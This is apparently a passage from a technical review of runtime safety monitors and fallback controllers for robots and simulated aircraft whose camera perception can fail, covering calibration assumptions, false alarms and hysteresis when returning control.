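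In a simulated test, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. The drone slowed down and kept a plan to land on the near side until it found a plan to land on the far side, then crossed. Another controller, which looked for an escape only after the camera failed, landed the drone on the road. When the drone's task was to land rather than cross the road, the safe escape was to fly away.

The safety guarantee depends on several assumptions:

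- The backup measurements are always exact.
- Disturbances such as wind stay within known limits.
- Camera errors stay within a chosen bound until the alarm.
- The alarm comes no later than the first step on which an error exceeds that bound.

The drone tests assumed a perfect monitor. Sinha and colleagues calibrated a real monitor on 100 runs of a simulated aircraft taxiing in changing weather. The camera network was trained on 40,000 images taken in clear morning weather, and rain often made its errors large enough for the aircraft to leave the runway. The fallback controller braked the aircraft to a stop. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the test runs.

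The calibration assumes that test conditions have the same distribution as the calibration runs. Unfamiliar weather could break this assumption, as could an attacker who shapes each false image to avoid an alarm. The aircraft test, unlike the delivery robot test, included wrong observations, but it was a simulation and did not report how much progress the aircraft lost by stopping. None of these experiments measured cost, reward and time in fallback together for a constrained policy with false observations.

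### Needless switching and handing control back

Some interventions are unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues found that more than 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so it could have continued safely in fewer than a fifth of them. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, a sudden change in the planned path triggered the fallback for one control step although nothing was wrong.

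The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the policy can regain control. If a robot has one false alarm every ten minutes and each interrupts it for five seconds, it loses less than 1% of its time. If it has to wait for a person after every alarm, it may never finish a long task. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. They add a way to return control and retrain the main controller after it proposes an unsafe action. Sinha and colleagues' method has no way to return control after an alarm.

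Returning control to the policy too soon can make the robot switch back and forth between controllers. Suppose the policy raises the speed by 0.02 m/s per step, the fallback lowers it by the same amount, and control switches in both directions at 1.49 m/s. The robot then changes controller at almost every step. If the fallback instead keeps control until the speed falls to 1.41 m/s, each controller acts for about four steps. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot is well inside the region from which the fallback can recover, which already provides a gap. Making the return threshold up to 20% stricter had no consistent effect in their simulations.

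Hysteresis doesn't help if the sensor is still wrong when the policy regains control. A monitor that predicts each reading from the last one detects a constant error only when it begins. If the fallback ends after ten steps without an alarm, the policy in the speed example regains control with the same faulty sensor and breaks the limit for the rest of the episode. The rule for handing control back should therefore require evidence that the sensor is accurate again, such as agreement with an independent sensor.
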